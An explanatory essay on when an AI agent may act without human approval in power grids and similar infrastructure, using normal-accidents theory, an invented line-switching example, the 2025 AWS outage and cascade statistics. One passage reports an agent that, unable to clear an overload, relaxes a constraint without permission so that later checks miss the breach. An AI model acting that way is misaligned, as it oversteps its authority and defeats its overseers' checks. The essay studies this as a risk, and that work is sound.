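# How to judge when an AI system is ready to act in tightly coupled infrastructure

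## The decision to be made and the terms it needs

In networks such as power grids, financial markets, air traffic control and supply chains, a disturbance in one place spreads quickly, often before anyone has worked out what happened. The organisations that run these networks already use AI to forecast demand, find faults and recommend actions to operators. Usually a person reads the recommendation and decides. At some point somebody proposes dropping that step for a class of actions, so that the AI system would switch the line, place the order or reroute the shipment itself, and staff would learn of it afterwards. Anyone who has to decide on such a proposal, or review someone else's decision, needs to know what would count as ready.

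*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how operations research could discipline generative AI, describes the change as a move from advice to action. This mainly changes what happens to mistakes. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the example of a misreported voltage limit that passes into a dispatch decision, which tells power stations how much to generate. Having a dispatcher read the recommendation first gives someone who knows the network one more chance to notice the error, and that chance is lost if the AI system acts on the recommendation directly.

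Requiring a person's approval guards against wrong actions, but it can make late ones more likely. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) points out that an overloaded network leaves little time to compute a remedy, because the correction has to come before the disruption spreads. A sound action may be useless if it waits ten minutes for approval. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) count both wrong actions and failures to act when needed among the central dangers of AI systems in infrastructure.

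### An invented example: relieving overloaded lines

The following case is invented and its figures are illustrative. A regional grid operator runs a network of high-voltage lines, each with a limit on the power it can carry. Engineers call a line congested when it exceeds its limit or a forecast shows that it will. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so the operator can't choose its route and has to relieve a line indirectly. One way is redispatch, in which power stations on one side of the overload generate less and stations on the other side generate more. Another is switching, in which the operator opens or closes circuit breakers to change the network's shape, which redistributes the power.

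The operator has installed an agent built on a language model. The agent reads measurements, weather forecasts and the maintenance schedule, runs a conventional power-flow calculation, and writes a proposal that includes the reasons for it. It produces about 40 proposals a day to change generator output or switch lines, and a dispatcher approves, alters or rejects each one. Management now wants the agent to carry out some of these proposals itself.

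Congestion cost Germany about €2.8 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025). Switching is a much cheaper way to deal with it than redispatch, but operators underuse it. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) notes that software optimises redispatch while people often still work out the switching by hand, which limits how much of it they do and how well. Staffing is another reason to automate. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, argues that wind and solar power make dispatchers' work grow with the size of the system, while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow in proportion. It gives no staffing figures, but the trend is plausible.

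Suppose the agent makes a mistake. It proposes opening a breaker to push power off line A. The power moves to the parallel line B, as intended, but a maintenance crew lowered B's limit that morning and the agent is still using the old one. B overloads. Its protective equipment disconnects it, and the power it was carrying moves to line C, which was already heavily loaded. Under the present arrangement, a dispatcher who remembers the crew on line B would reject the proposal. Under the proposed arrangement, nobody checks the action until B's alarm sounds, and by then the outcome depends on how much more power C can carry.

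Some mistakes are harder to see even for a reviewer who does look. Zhang and colleagues point to switching plans whose final state is safe (the grid could lose any single component and still keep within its limits) but which break a limit at an earlier step. A reviewer who checks only the final state would pass such a plan.

### What the terms mean

*Tight coupling* means that a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack, delay or substitution between them. A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each failure helps cause the next. Lines A, B and C show how tight coupling can lead to a cascade. Had B been half empty that morning, the same wrong number would have done no harm and might never have been noticed. An operator can judge the likely damage much better from the slack around a mistake than from the size of the mistake.

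Failures do not always spread through the part of the system that the operator is watching. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) notes that gaps in voltage control were among the factors behind the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. An agent that kept every line below its power limit but ignored voltage could do its stated job perfectly and still leave the grid unsafe.

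*Capability* is what an AI system can do. *Authority* is what its owner permits it to do without a new human decision. People constantly treat capability as grounds for authority, usually after an impressive demonstration. But it can be sensible to give a capable system no authority, and simple devices such as protective relays have long had a great deal of it. Dai and colleagues consider model quality necessary but not, in itself, evidence of safe operation. They also ask for clear rules on who may decide what, and for records that let someone inspect an action afterwards.

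The limits of a language-model agent's authority are unusually hard to define. Zhang and colleagues observe that energy systems authorise actions, such as an order, an operating step or a setting, whereas an agent accepts a goal and works out the actions itself. In one of their examples, an agent must clear an overload, but no permitted combination of measures will do it. The agent relaxes one of the constraints without permission and solves the easier problem. A later check may miss the breach because it runs against the altered problem. An authorisation that says only "It may relieve overloads" is therefore too loose for anyone to sign.

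The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions and limits within which the AI system may use its authority. Conditions describe the state of the world, such as the weather or which lines are in service, and limits restrict what the system does, such as how far it may change a generator's output. The *fallback* is the non-AI control, automatic or manual, that takes over when the AI system is withdrawn. Switching the system off is easy, but the fallback then has to take over as fast as the grid is changing, from whatever state the system left it in. The table gives an example of each term from a grid, a market and a supply chain.

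| Term | Power grid | Financial market | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Power shifts to parallel lines the moment one line opens | A price move on one exchange reaches traders on others within a fraction of a second | A factory with half a day's parts in stock stops when one delivery fails |
| Cascade | One line disconnects and its power overloads the next | Falling prices trigger automatic sales, which push prices lower | A closed port stops several factories, and their customers then run short |
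| Capability | Finding a switching plan that clears an overload | Splitting a large order so that it moves the price less | Predicting next week's demand for each product |
| Authority | Changing a generator's output, up to a set amount, without approval | Trading the firm's money up to a daily limit | Ordering from approved suppliers up to a set sum |
| Operating envelope | Only with no storm warning and with voltages in their normal range | Only in regular trading hours and inside a set price band | Only for listed goods while demand stays near its usual level |
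| Fallback | Dispatchers working with conventional software | The firm's systems cancel open orders and human traders take over | A fixed reordering rule, with planners handling exceptions |

### Three things that "mature" can mean

When the operator's managers say the agent is mature enough to act, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other two.

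They may mean that the technology is well tested. Engineers express this with readiness scales, which NASA first devised for space hardware. These scales grade how far a technology has been developed and tested, from a basic idea to proven use in its real setting.

They may instead mean that the grid can absorb the agent's errors. Concern about this comes from normal-accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that combine tight coupling with *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Sharma and Pursiainen apply the idea to AI in infrastructure, where a small internal fault can spread through network dependencies and become an outage.

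Or they may mean staged autonomy, in which the operator has extended the agent's authority in stages, using evidence from each stage to justify the next. Zhang and colleagues offer a version for energy systems with levels from A0 (no adoption) to A5 (supervised autonomy), and they specify the evidence each promotion requires.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The agent could have an excellent test record but work in a grid so heavily loaded that its first mistake blacks out a city. A crude script with hardly any testing might do no harm for years in a grid with plenty of spare capacity. A year of approved proposals, all from mild weather, is real evidence, but it provides little information about how the agent would perform in an ice storm. Zhang and colleagues include this problem among the failures they predict, where a system earns autonomy in normal conditions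 and has to justify it in rare ones. A manager who hears "it is mature" should ask which claim the speaker means, and then ask for evidence on the others.

### How far AI acts in such systems in late 2026

Most AI in grid operation gives advice or does office work. In an International Energy Agency survey of utilities and system operators, reproduced in *Grid connection applications in Korea, 2023-2024*, 23% used AI in real-time operation, compared with 54% in planning grid development and almost 70% in maintaining assets and planning operations. The 23% covers any real-time use, including advice, so the share that lets AI act is no larger and probably much smaller.

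The operators' own descriptions are consistent with this. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning to the Texas grid's operators as a source of insights and recommendations. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants, but its chief strategy officer said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The real tool most similar to the invented agent is GridOptions, from the Dutch and German operator TenneT, which suggests switching plans but does not carry them out. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans of this kind could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%.

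Utilities are held back partly by the lack of a usable record. Most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Regulators have started to ask how utilities use AI, and New York's Public Service Commission will require them to report on it twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). In Europe, the grid operators' association, ENTSO-E (2025), has called for clear liability rules for AI in control rooms and for guarantees that AI will support human operators without displacing their oversight. The EU's AI Act does not settle the matter for them, since, as Sharma and Pursiainen read it, the Act permits fully automated operation of critical infrastructure but requires that people be able to oversee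 the systems it classes as high-risk.

Bounded automatic control differs from advice, and much of it is old. Protective relays disconnect lines without human approval, and for decades trading programs have placed orders that no person approves one by one, within limits that brokers and exchanges set beforehand. It is harder to establish how much of this control now relies on AI. Sharma and Pursiainen consider full automation suitable for jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided the system has preset safety constraints and a fallback. Their account doesn't show how many such systems are installed. Zhang and colleagues would keep agents out of that fastest band altogether, because protection needs equipment that behaves the same way every time and that engineers can test as a type. The two positions are compatible if narrow controllers with fixed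 behaviour do the millisecond work and agents handle only decisions that take minutes or longer, as the invented agent would.

Official US guidance is still at an early stage. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples of systems operators may use range from diagnostic assistants to autonomous robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers.

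Open-ended agents, which take a goal and choose their own steps and tools, have rarely been used outside the laboratory in this field. Zhang and colleagues call them rare in energy and say that the few prototypes act on simulators. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes its testbed, in which agents run simulation studies for transmission operators, as a first step. A laboratory result from supply chains is more encouraging. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which teams of AI agents played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of ordering and stock, at lower total cost than human teams. The game has delays and feedback, as real supply chains do, but a bad order affects only the score. An operator that let the invented agent switch real lines would be going beyond all of these cases, with little field experience elsewhere to draw on.

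## What normal-accidents theory says about adding an autonomous actor

An operator with no comparable case has to reason from how such systems generally fail. Normal-accidents theory is the best-known attempt to explain those failures, and its conclusions are pessimistic. Perrow began developing it in 1979 with a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published the full argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

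### Component failures and system accidents

Most accidents are what Perrow calls component failure accidents, in which one or two parts fail and the damage follows a route that an engineer could have traced beforehand. In a *system accident*, several failures, often trivial ones, combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Engineers can search for component failures by taking each part in turn and asking how it might break. *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations*, a survey of accident theories from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that there are far too many combinations to check in the same way. In a plant with 1,000 parts, there are about 166 million possible sets of three.

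Four things went wrong within thirteen seconds at Three Mile Island, according to *Book Review*, which Piccard (2011) wrote for a university course. Two cooling pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started, but their valves had been shut since maintenance work two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose in the reactor until a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control panel showed the valve as closed because its light indicated only that the command to close had gone out. Cooling water escaped for 140 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators followed their procedures and cut back the emergency water the reactor needed.

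The hypothetical grid agent could repeat the mistake with the light. If it logs an order to open a breaker and then plans as if the breaker were open, but the breaker has jammed closed, every later calculation that relies on that assumption will be wrong.

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, though they may still be very rare. Interactive complexity produces unforeseen combinations of failures, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. Perrow's signs of tight coupling include processes that can't wait, steps that must happen in a fixed order, only one way to reach the goal, and little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must also plan every buffer in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise one.

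Perrow charted a range of systems by these two properties. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, and assembly lines are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Power grids, like dams and railways, are tightly coupled, but their interactions are mostly *linear*, meaning that they follow a planned or visible sequence. Perrow therefore did not place grids among the systems most prone to system accidents. The overload that moved from line A to B to C fits this placement, because it spread fast but anyone who had the right limit for line B could have predicted it.

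Adding the agent may change where the grid belongs on Perrow's chart. According to Piccard's summary, the features of a complex system include connections between parts that are not consecutive steps in a process, unfamiliar feedback loops, indirect sources of information and processes that people only partly understand. The agent brings all of these. It combines weather, maintenance and measurement data in one program, so a single misreading can affect switching across the whole region. Its actions change the measurements it uses to plan its next ones, and nobody can fully trace how a language model gets from its inputs to a plan. An operator could therefore move a linear, tightly coupled system toward the worst corner of the chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled, without changing any wiring. How far it would move is uncertain, since the chart rests on Perrow's judgement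 and grids have changed a good deal since 1984.

A system's complexity and coupling can also change from one day to the next. SINTEF cites the psychologist Karl Weick's study of the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. The airport was overcrowded and visibility was poor that day, which made it more complex and more tightly coupled than usual for the controllers. Likewise, a grid with two lines out of service during a storm is more complex and more tightly coupled than the grid the agent's managers see on an average afternoon.

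### Why another safeguard may not help

Perrow argues that the backups and checks usually added to manage a risky component can each interact with everything already in the system. One of his examples is a false warning of missile attack. The American warning system continually sent test messages to its command posts to prove that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two. In another of his examples, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply of a Ranger space probe before it reached the moon.

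*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts this argument about redundancy but holds that Perrow concluded too much from it. Backups are only one way to make a system safer, and the paper ranks them among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts or fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, and several of these reduce complexity. This seems right, and it makes the theory more useful to a grid operator, who can often choose a simpler arrangement.

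They also point out that accidents can happen when nothing has failed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. A second copy of the software would have done the same. An operator who plans to have one AI system check another faces this problem if both have learned the same wrong assumption.

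### Who should have discretion

Perrow's argument about organisations bears most directly on authority. In a complex system, the people nearest the trouble need discretion, because no manual covers a situation its writers didn't imagine. Tight coupling requires central control and well-drilled procedures, because the response has to be fast and coordinated. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both at once, and Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both".

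An AI agent might combine speed and coordination with discretion, since one program can watch the whole region, act within seconds and still work out a response that no procedure contains. Normal-accidents theory gives some support to using such an agent, because tight coupling demands speed and coordination, but much less to giving it discretion. Perrow wanted operators to have discretion because their daily experience of the plant might show them that the manual was wrong. An agent should have it only if it can recognise when its own picture of the grid is wrong, which it could not do in the example of line B.

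Because Perrow saw no organisational cure, he sorted technologies by how much damage they could do and how much it would cost to replace them. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate but improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. The same sorting can be applied to giving an AI agent authority to act on the grid. The grid is indispensable, but the agent's autonomy is not, because dispatchers are already in place to approve its actions. Since keeping that approval costs little, even a small chance of a large blackout weighs heavily against autonomy. That changes if dispatchers become scarce, or if their approval regularly comes too late to relieve an overload.

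Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Weick, replied that some organisations, which they called *high-reliability organisations*, already manage what Perrow thought impossible. According to figures from La Porte and a colleague, quoted by SINTEF, an aircraft carrier typically completes over 10,000 landings in a six-month deployment without an accident. The researchers put this down to people with overlapping jobs who watch one another and correct mistakes immediately. In busy periods, authority passes from the highest in rank to whoever knows most about the problem. Weick added that a strong shared culture can replace central control, because people who have absorbed the same habits act alike without orders.

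Dulac and colleagues answer that carriers and air traffic control are safe because they are loosely coupled. Aircraft can wait or divert, and controllers keep them well apart and hand them over between separate sectors under strict rules. The most junior sailor on a carrier may stop a landing but not order one. A grid operator could copy this by letting the agent cancel a switching operation but not start one, although cancelling is not always safe on an overloaded network. The high-reliability researchers also studied the management of a utility grid, which Perrow's chart classes as tightly coupled, so the objection about loose coupling is weaker for grids, the case that matters most here.

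The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The close calls in the record, including some from the Cuban missile crisis, persuaded him that Perrow's theory fitted better, although the absence of an accidental war had seemed to favour the high-reliability side. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes a later attempt to reconcile the two views by looking at how organisations change over time. In this account, a reliable organisation slowly drifts away from its written procedures while nothing goes wrong, and its staff can no longer coordinate tightly when an emergency demands it.

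The two camps give much the same advice about the agent. If reliability comes from people with overlapping duties who catch one another's errors, then no longer requiring the dispatcher's approval removes one of those checks. Someone who finds Perrow too pessimistic still has to say what will replace that check.

### Can anyone measure or refute the theory?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's terms are ill-defined and that the theory covers very few accidents and has little relevance to policy. Perrow's later writing supports the point about coverage. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tried hard to be safe but failures still combined to defeat their efforts. Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima meets that standard, because Perrow blames management for both.

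The theory is also hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013) argue in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that a long record without a system accident doesn't rule out a future one, and that whether an event counts as a system accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. They still want designers and operators to use the theory, because so few of them act as though it were true.

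These objections rule out some uses of the theory, such as scoring a system's interactive complexity as 7 out of 10 in a safety case, because the number would be meaningless. Coupling is easier to measure, since in some networks engineers can put a number on how far a disturbance spreads. Otherwise, the theory works best as a source of questions. For example, a reviewer can ask whether a new program reads data that other safeguards also depend on, without settling whether Perrow was right about nuclear power.

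### Where AI belongs on the chart

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of the time in the complex but loosely coupled part of Perrow's chart. It was complex because nobody could interpret how a large neural network reached its output, and loosely coupled because few systems fed one model's output directly into another. They expected future AI to be tightly coupled. They also proposed considering two further properties: availability, since models that anyone can obtain spread the points of failure around the world, and incompleteness, since a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar data.

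One of their examples is a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. They recommend a confirmation screen, on which a person must agree before the car acts, because this loosens the coupling. The managers in the invented example propose the reverse, which is to end the dispatcher's approval of each plan. With that approval, the agent is in the loosely coupled part of the chart. Without it, the agent moves to the tightly coupled part, even though its software hasn't changed. The essay identifies the change that creates the added risk, but it contains no measurements that would show how large that risk is.

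*Machine Failing* (Ding, Texas National Security Review, 2024) offers a rival explanation of accidents that involve software. Ding blames decisions made years earlier, when contractors built military systems to a fixed specification and future users had little say until the end. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing, then shot it down, killing 290 people. Their display did not show the rate of change in altitude. An engineer with combat experience had argued for that feature during development and lost. In Iraq in 2003, three of the Patriot air-defence system's twelve engagements involved friendly aircraft. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises.

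Ding's evidence is strongest where someone knew about the fault and nobody fixed it, because Perrow's theory is about surprises. It is weaker in other cases, such as the Patriot errors that came from radars standing close together and creating false missile tracks. Ding accepts that these would have been hard to foresee. The article's positive example is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its developers worked closely with users and made several fixes within 12 hours when the software faltered, but this was a single operation that lasted 17 days.

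The two explanations can both be true of the same accident, and Ding argues that poor development is one way organisations end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. This gives the grid operator an easy check. The dispatchers have been rejecting some of the agent's proposals, and their reasons amount to a list of known faults. If the developers have never seen that list, the operator has an ordinary communication problem to fix before it worries about failures that are harder to explain.

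### A worked case: the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB failed in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. According to heise's *AWS Outage*, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the messaging service Signal was down for part of that time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes conventional automation and doesn't mention AI. But the automation changed a live system without human approval, which is the kind of authority the grid managers want to give their agent.

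Other programs find DynamoDB through an address record. At AWS, one program wrote plans for these records, and three copies of another, called Enactors, applied them. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it reached the main record, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left the main record empty. None of the Enactors could install another plan, so staff had to repair the record by hand.

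Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread. The program that manages AWS's physical servers must check in with each one every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many servers to register again that registrations expired before it could finish them, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program.

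New servers then started without working network connections because a backlog of settings had built up. Automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment and took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal to get the capacity back.

This could be a system accident or an ordinary design fault. AWS names a single root cause, a *race condition*, which is a fault whose outcome depends on which of two programs acts first. Programmers know this kind of error well, and a second check just before the program wrote its data would probably have prevented it. Perrow would still have been wary of blaming a single cause. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), he observed that owners like to describe an accident as "discrete", meaning that one thing broke and they have fixed it.

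That article gives four marks of a normal accident: warnings that make sense only in hindsight, several design or equipment failures, some operator error, and combined damage far greater than the separate faults would cause. The outage had several design failures, which together did far more damage than any would have done alone. AWS reports no operator error. As for warnings, the race condition had gone unnoticed, but the dependence on DynamoDB was already known. A failure of the same database in the region had disrupted other services in September 2015, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* acknowledged at the time.

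The address record was wrong for about two and a half hours, and the other twelve hours of disruption came after engineers had repaired it. This timing suggests that an ordinary design fault started the outage, but that tight coupling and interactions nobody had prepared for caused most of its length. The outage also supports Silvast and Kelman's point about boundaries, since an analyst who looks only at the Enactors will find a bug, while one who looks at the whole region will find something close to a system accident. It supports Perrow's warning about redundancy too, because the fault needed two Enactors and AWS ran more than one for resilience, though a single Enactor might well have caused other outages.

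AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the race condition. Several of its other remedies loosen the coupling. One limits how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. Another slows incoming work when a queue grows long. Unlike the race condition fix, these should help against faults that nobody has found yet.

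### Loosening the coupling first

Perrow came to favour the same kind of remedy. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) recommends breaking systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this is less efficient. Both Perrow and his critics cite air traffic control as a system that people made safer by separating its parts.

Under normal-accidents theory, a reviewer deciding on an AI's authority therefore asks two questions before testing its accuracy. The first is whether the AI adds interactions that nobody can see or removes slack. The second is whether the operator can loosen the coupling before granting authority. The table applies these questions to the invented agent.

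| Warning sign | Question about the agent | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Little slack | How much room will the parallel lines have after it switches? | Require spare capacity on them before it acts |
| No time to wait | How soon may one action follow another? | Make it wait for fresh measurements |
| Only one way to reach the goal | What else could relieve the line if the action fails? | Keep a generator ready to change its output |
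| Shared connections | Which data affect all of its actions? | Have a separate program check line limits against maintenance records |
| Indirect information | Does it read a breaker's real position or its own last command? | Use the measured position |

The answers will sometimes favour the agent. If it spots overloads an hour earlier than dispatchers do, it adds slack by allowing more time to respond. But its savings may come from running lines closer to their limits, which uses up the spare capacity that would have absorbed its mistakes. The operator may have to spend part of those savings on wider margins. If the operator can't afford them, or if every parallel line is already nearly full, the theory implies that the action should stay with the dispatchers, even if the agent has an excellent record.

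## Measuring how far one wrong action would spread

Engineers have two established ways to measure how tightly coupled a power grid is. One uses outage records to estimate how many further failures each failure leads to on average. The other works out what would happen if a particular automatic action went wrong. An operator needs both because the average describes the whole grid, while the agent will act on particular lines on particular days.

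### Counting the failures that follow a failure

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and co-authors model blackouts with mathematics also used for epidemics. In their *branching model*, a cascade proceeds in stages, starting with the initial failures in stage zero. Each initial failure causes a random number of failures in stage one, those cause failures in stage two in the same way, and the cascade ends at the first stage with no failures. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) uses λ (lambda) for the *propagation rate*, the average number of failures that each failure causes in the next stage.

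The average size of a cascade depends on λ and on θ (theta), the average number of initial failures. Stage one has θλ failures on average, stage two has θλ², and so on, which gives a total of θ(1 + λ + λ² + …). If λ is below 1, the series in brackets has a finite sum, S. Multiplying S by λ gives the same series without its first term, so S − λS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − λ). So the average total, including the initial failures, is θ/(1 − λ). One initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9.

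When λ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. A cascade may still die out by chance, but it can also grow until something stops it. Real blackouts usually stop short of the whole network, perhaps because operators cut off some customers to reduce the load on the rest of the grid, or because the grid splits into separate islands. Dobson and colleagues call this saturation, and they estimate λ only from the stages before it sets in.

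To estimate λ from real records, an analyst has to sort outages into cascades and stages, usually from their times alone. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied about nine years of records from a grid with some 200 lines. Operators usually finish their response within an hour, so Ren and Dobson counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Automatic equipment finishes within a minute, so they counted a gap of more than a minute as the start of a new stage. This gave 226 cascades containing 396 outages, of which 296 were initial outages and 100 were "children" of earlier ones. Any of the 396 could have been a parent, so λ was 100/396, or about 0.25. Moving the boundary between stages to two minutes made little difference.

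The times of two outages don't show that one caused the other. If a storm knocks down two lines ten minutes apart, this method counts the second as a child of the first. Ren and Dobson accept this and claim only that the model reproduces the number of failures in each cascade. An estimate of λ therefore reflects both tight coupling and shared bad weather, so anyone comparing λ before and after an AI system arrives should use periods with similar weather.

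### How fewer errors can do more damage

For illustration, suppose the regional operator has one initial failure a month from switching and dispatch errors (θ = 1), and λ is 0.6. The expected total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 failures a month. The agent then takes over and makes half as many errors, so θ falls to 0.5. But it also saves money by using up spare capacity on the parallel lines, so λ rises to 0.85. The expected total is now 0.5/(1 − 0.85), or about 3.3 failures a month, which is higher than before even though the agent makes fewer errors than the people did.

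| Illustrative case | Initial failures a month (θ) | Propagation rate (λ) | Expected total a month | Chance that one initial failure grows to 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers approve each action | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| The agent acts alone | 0.5 | 0.85 | 3.3 | About 1 in 13 |

The last column assumes, as Dobson and his co-authors do, that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. Half as many cascades start and the average total rises by only a third, but cascades of 20 or more failures become about seven times as frequent.

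Under the formula, halving θ lowers the expected total only if 1 − λ shrinks by less than half. Here 1 − λ starts at 0.4, so the agent's advantage disappears once λ reaches 0.8. An agent could also lower λ, for instance by keeping wider margins than dispatchers do. If it halved θ and lowered λ to 0.5, the expected total would fall to 1. A manager who reports only the agent's error rate is reporting θ and omitting λ, which may matter more.

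### What outage records show

Published estimates for real grids are lower than the illustrative ones, at least on average. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. The average λ was 0.29, close to the 0.25 from the smaller grid.

The rate rises steeply within a cascade, which the average doesn't show. The 6,254 initial outages had 1,143 children, a rate of 0.18, and those children had 434 of their own, a rate of 0.38. The rate was 0.52 at the third stage and 0.68 at the fourth, then levelled off at about 0.75. An outage leads to about 0.4 more on average when λ is 0.29, and to three more when λ is 0.75. The invented operator's 0.6 and 0.85 would be alarming as yearly averages, but they are close to this utility's rates once a cascade was under way.

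Each outage puts more strain on the remaining lines, which would explain the rise. Selection may also explain part of it, since cascades that reach a fifth stage probably tend to begin when the grid is already in trouble. Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing propagation at an early stage prevents more long cascades than reducing it later. This favours stopping the hypothetical agent at the first outage it did not expect, before it tries to fix the problem with more switching.

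The chance that a cascade becomes large depends heavily on the weather. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used 14 years of utility records and defined a large cascade as one with ten or more stages. Based on a curve fitted to the data, the chance was 0.4% without storms, 3.7% during storms, and 1% at peak hours (3 to 8 p.m.). A single yearly figure for coupling would therefore be too high for most days and far too low for stormy ones.

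These estimates need a lot of data. Ren and Dobson found that one year of records from the 200-line grid, about 25 cascades, gave an estimate of λ with a standard deviation of 0.14. A rise from 0.6 to 0.85 is less than two standard deviations, so a small operator could easily miss it in the agent's first year. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cascades. A large utility can collect data faster. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the probability of a large cascade to within a factor of 1.5, and that collecting them would take 1.3 years. That seems too short, because 6,687 cascades in 14 years is about 480 a year, so 1,000 would take about two years. Either way, the operator would have to give the agent authority before learning its effect on λ.

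Counting only line outages can also make a grid look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counted line outages, lost customer demand and points cut off from the network together. Estimated propagation was higher than for any one type alone, and so closer to the critical value of 1. Records kept to the nearest minute also lump together everything that automatic protection does within that minute. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) uses utility data to model those fast outages separately.

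Before the agent has any authority, only simulation can estimate its effect. Engineers calculate what share of a failed line's power would move to each of the other lines. If line B is carrying 400 megawatts (MW) and the share for line C is 0.5, losing B adds 200 MW to C. A simulation can then trace which failures could lead to which others. To keep the calculation manageable, it has to ignore very small shares, below a chosen cut-off. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) shows that a lower cut-off includes more paths for a cascade and typically gives a higher estimate of risk. A developer could therefore make the agent look safer by raising the cut-off. Reviewers should ask for results at several cut-offs, and should trust the comparison between the grid with and without the agent more than either estimate alone.

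### Large blackouts and the cost of preventing small ones

Most cascades are tiny, but blackout sizes have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but much more common than the small ones would suggest. *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* (Dobson, 2019) plots blackouts in the western North American grid from 1984 to 2006. The chance of a blackout exceeding a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts above 10,000 MW are about a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW. If the tail were thin, blackouts ten times larger than usual would practically never happen.

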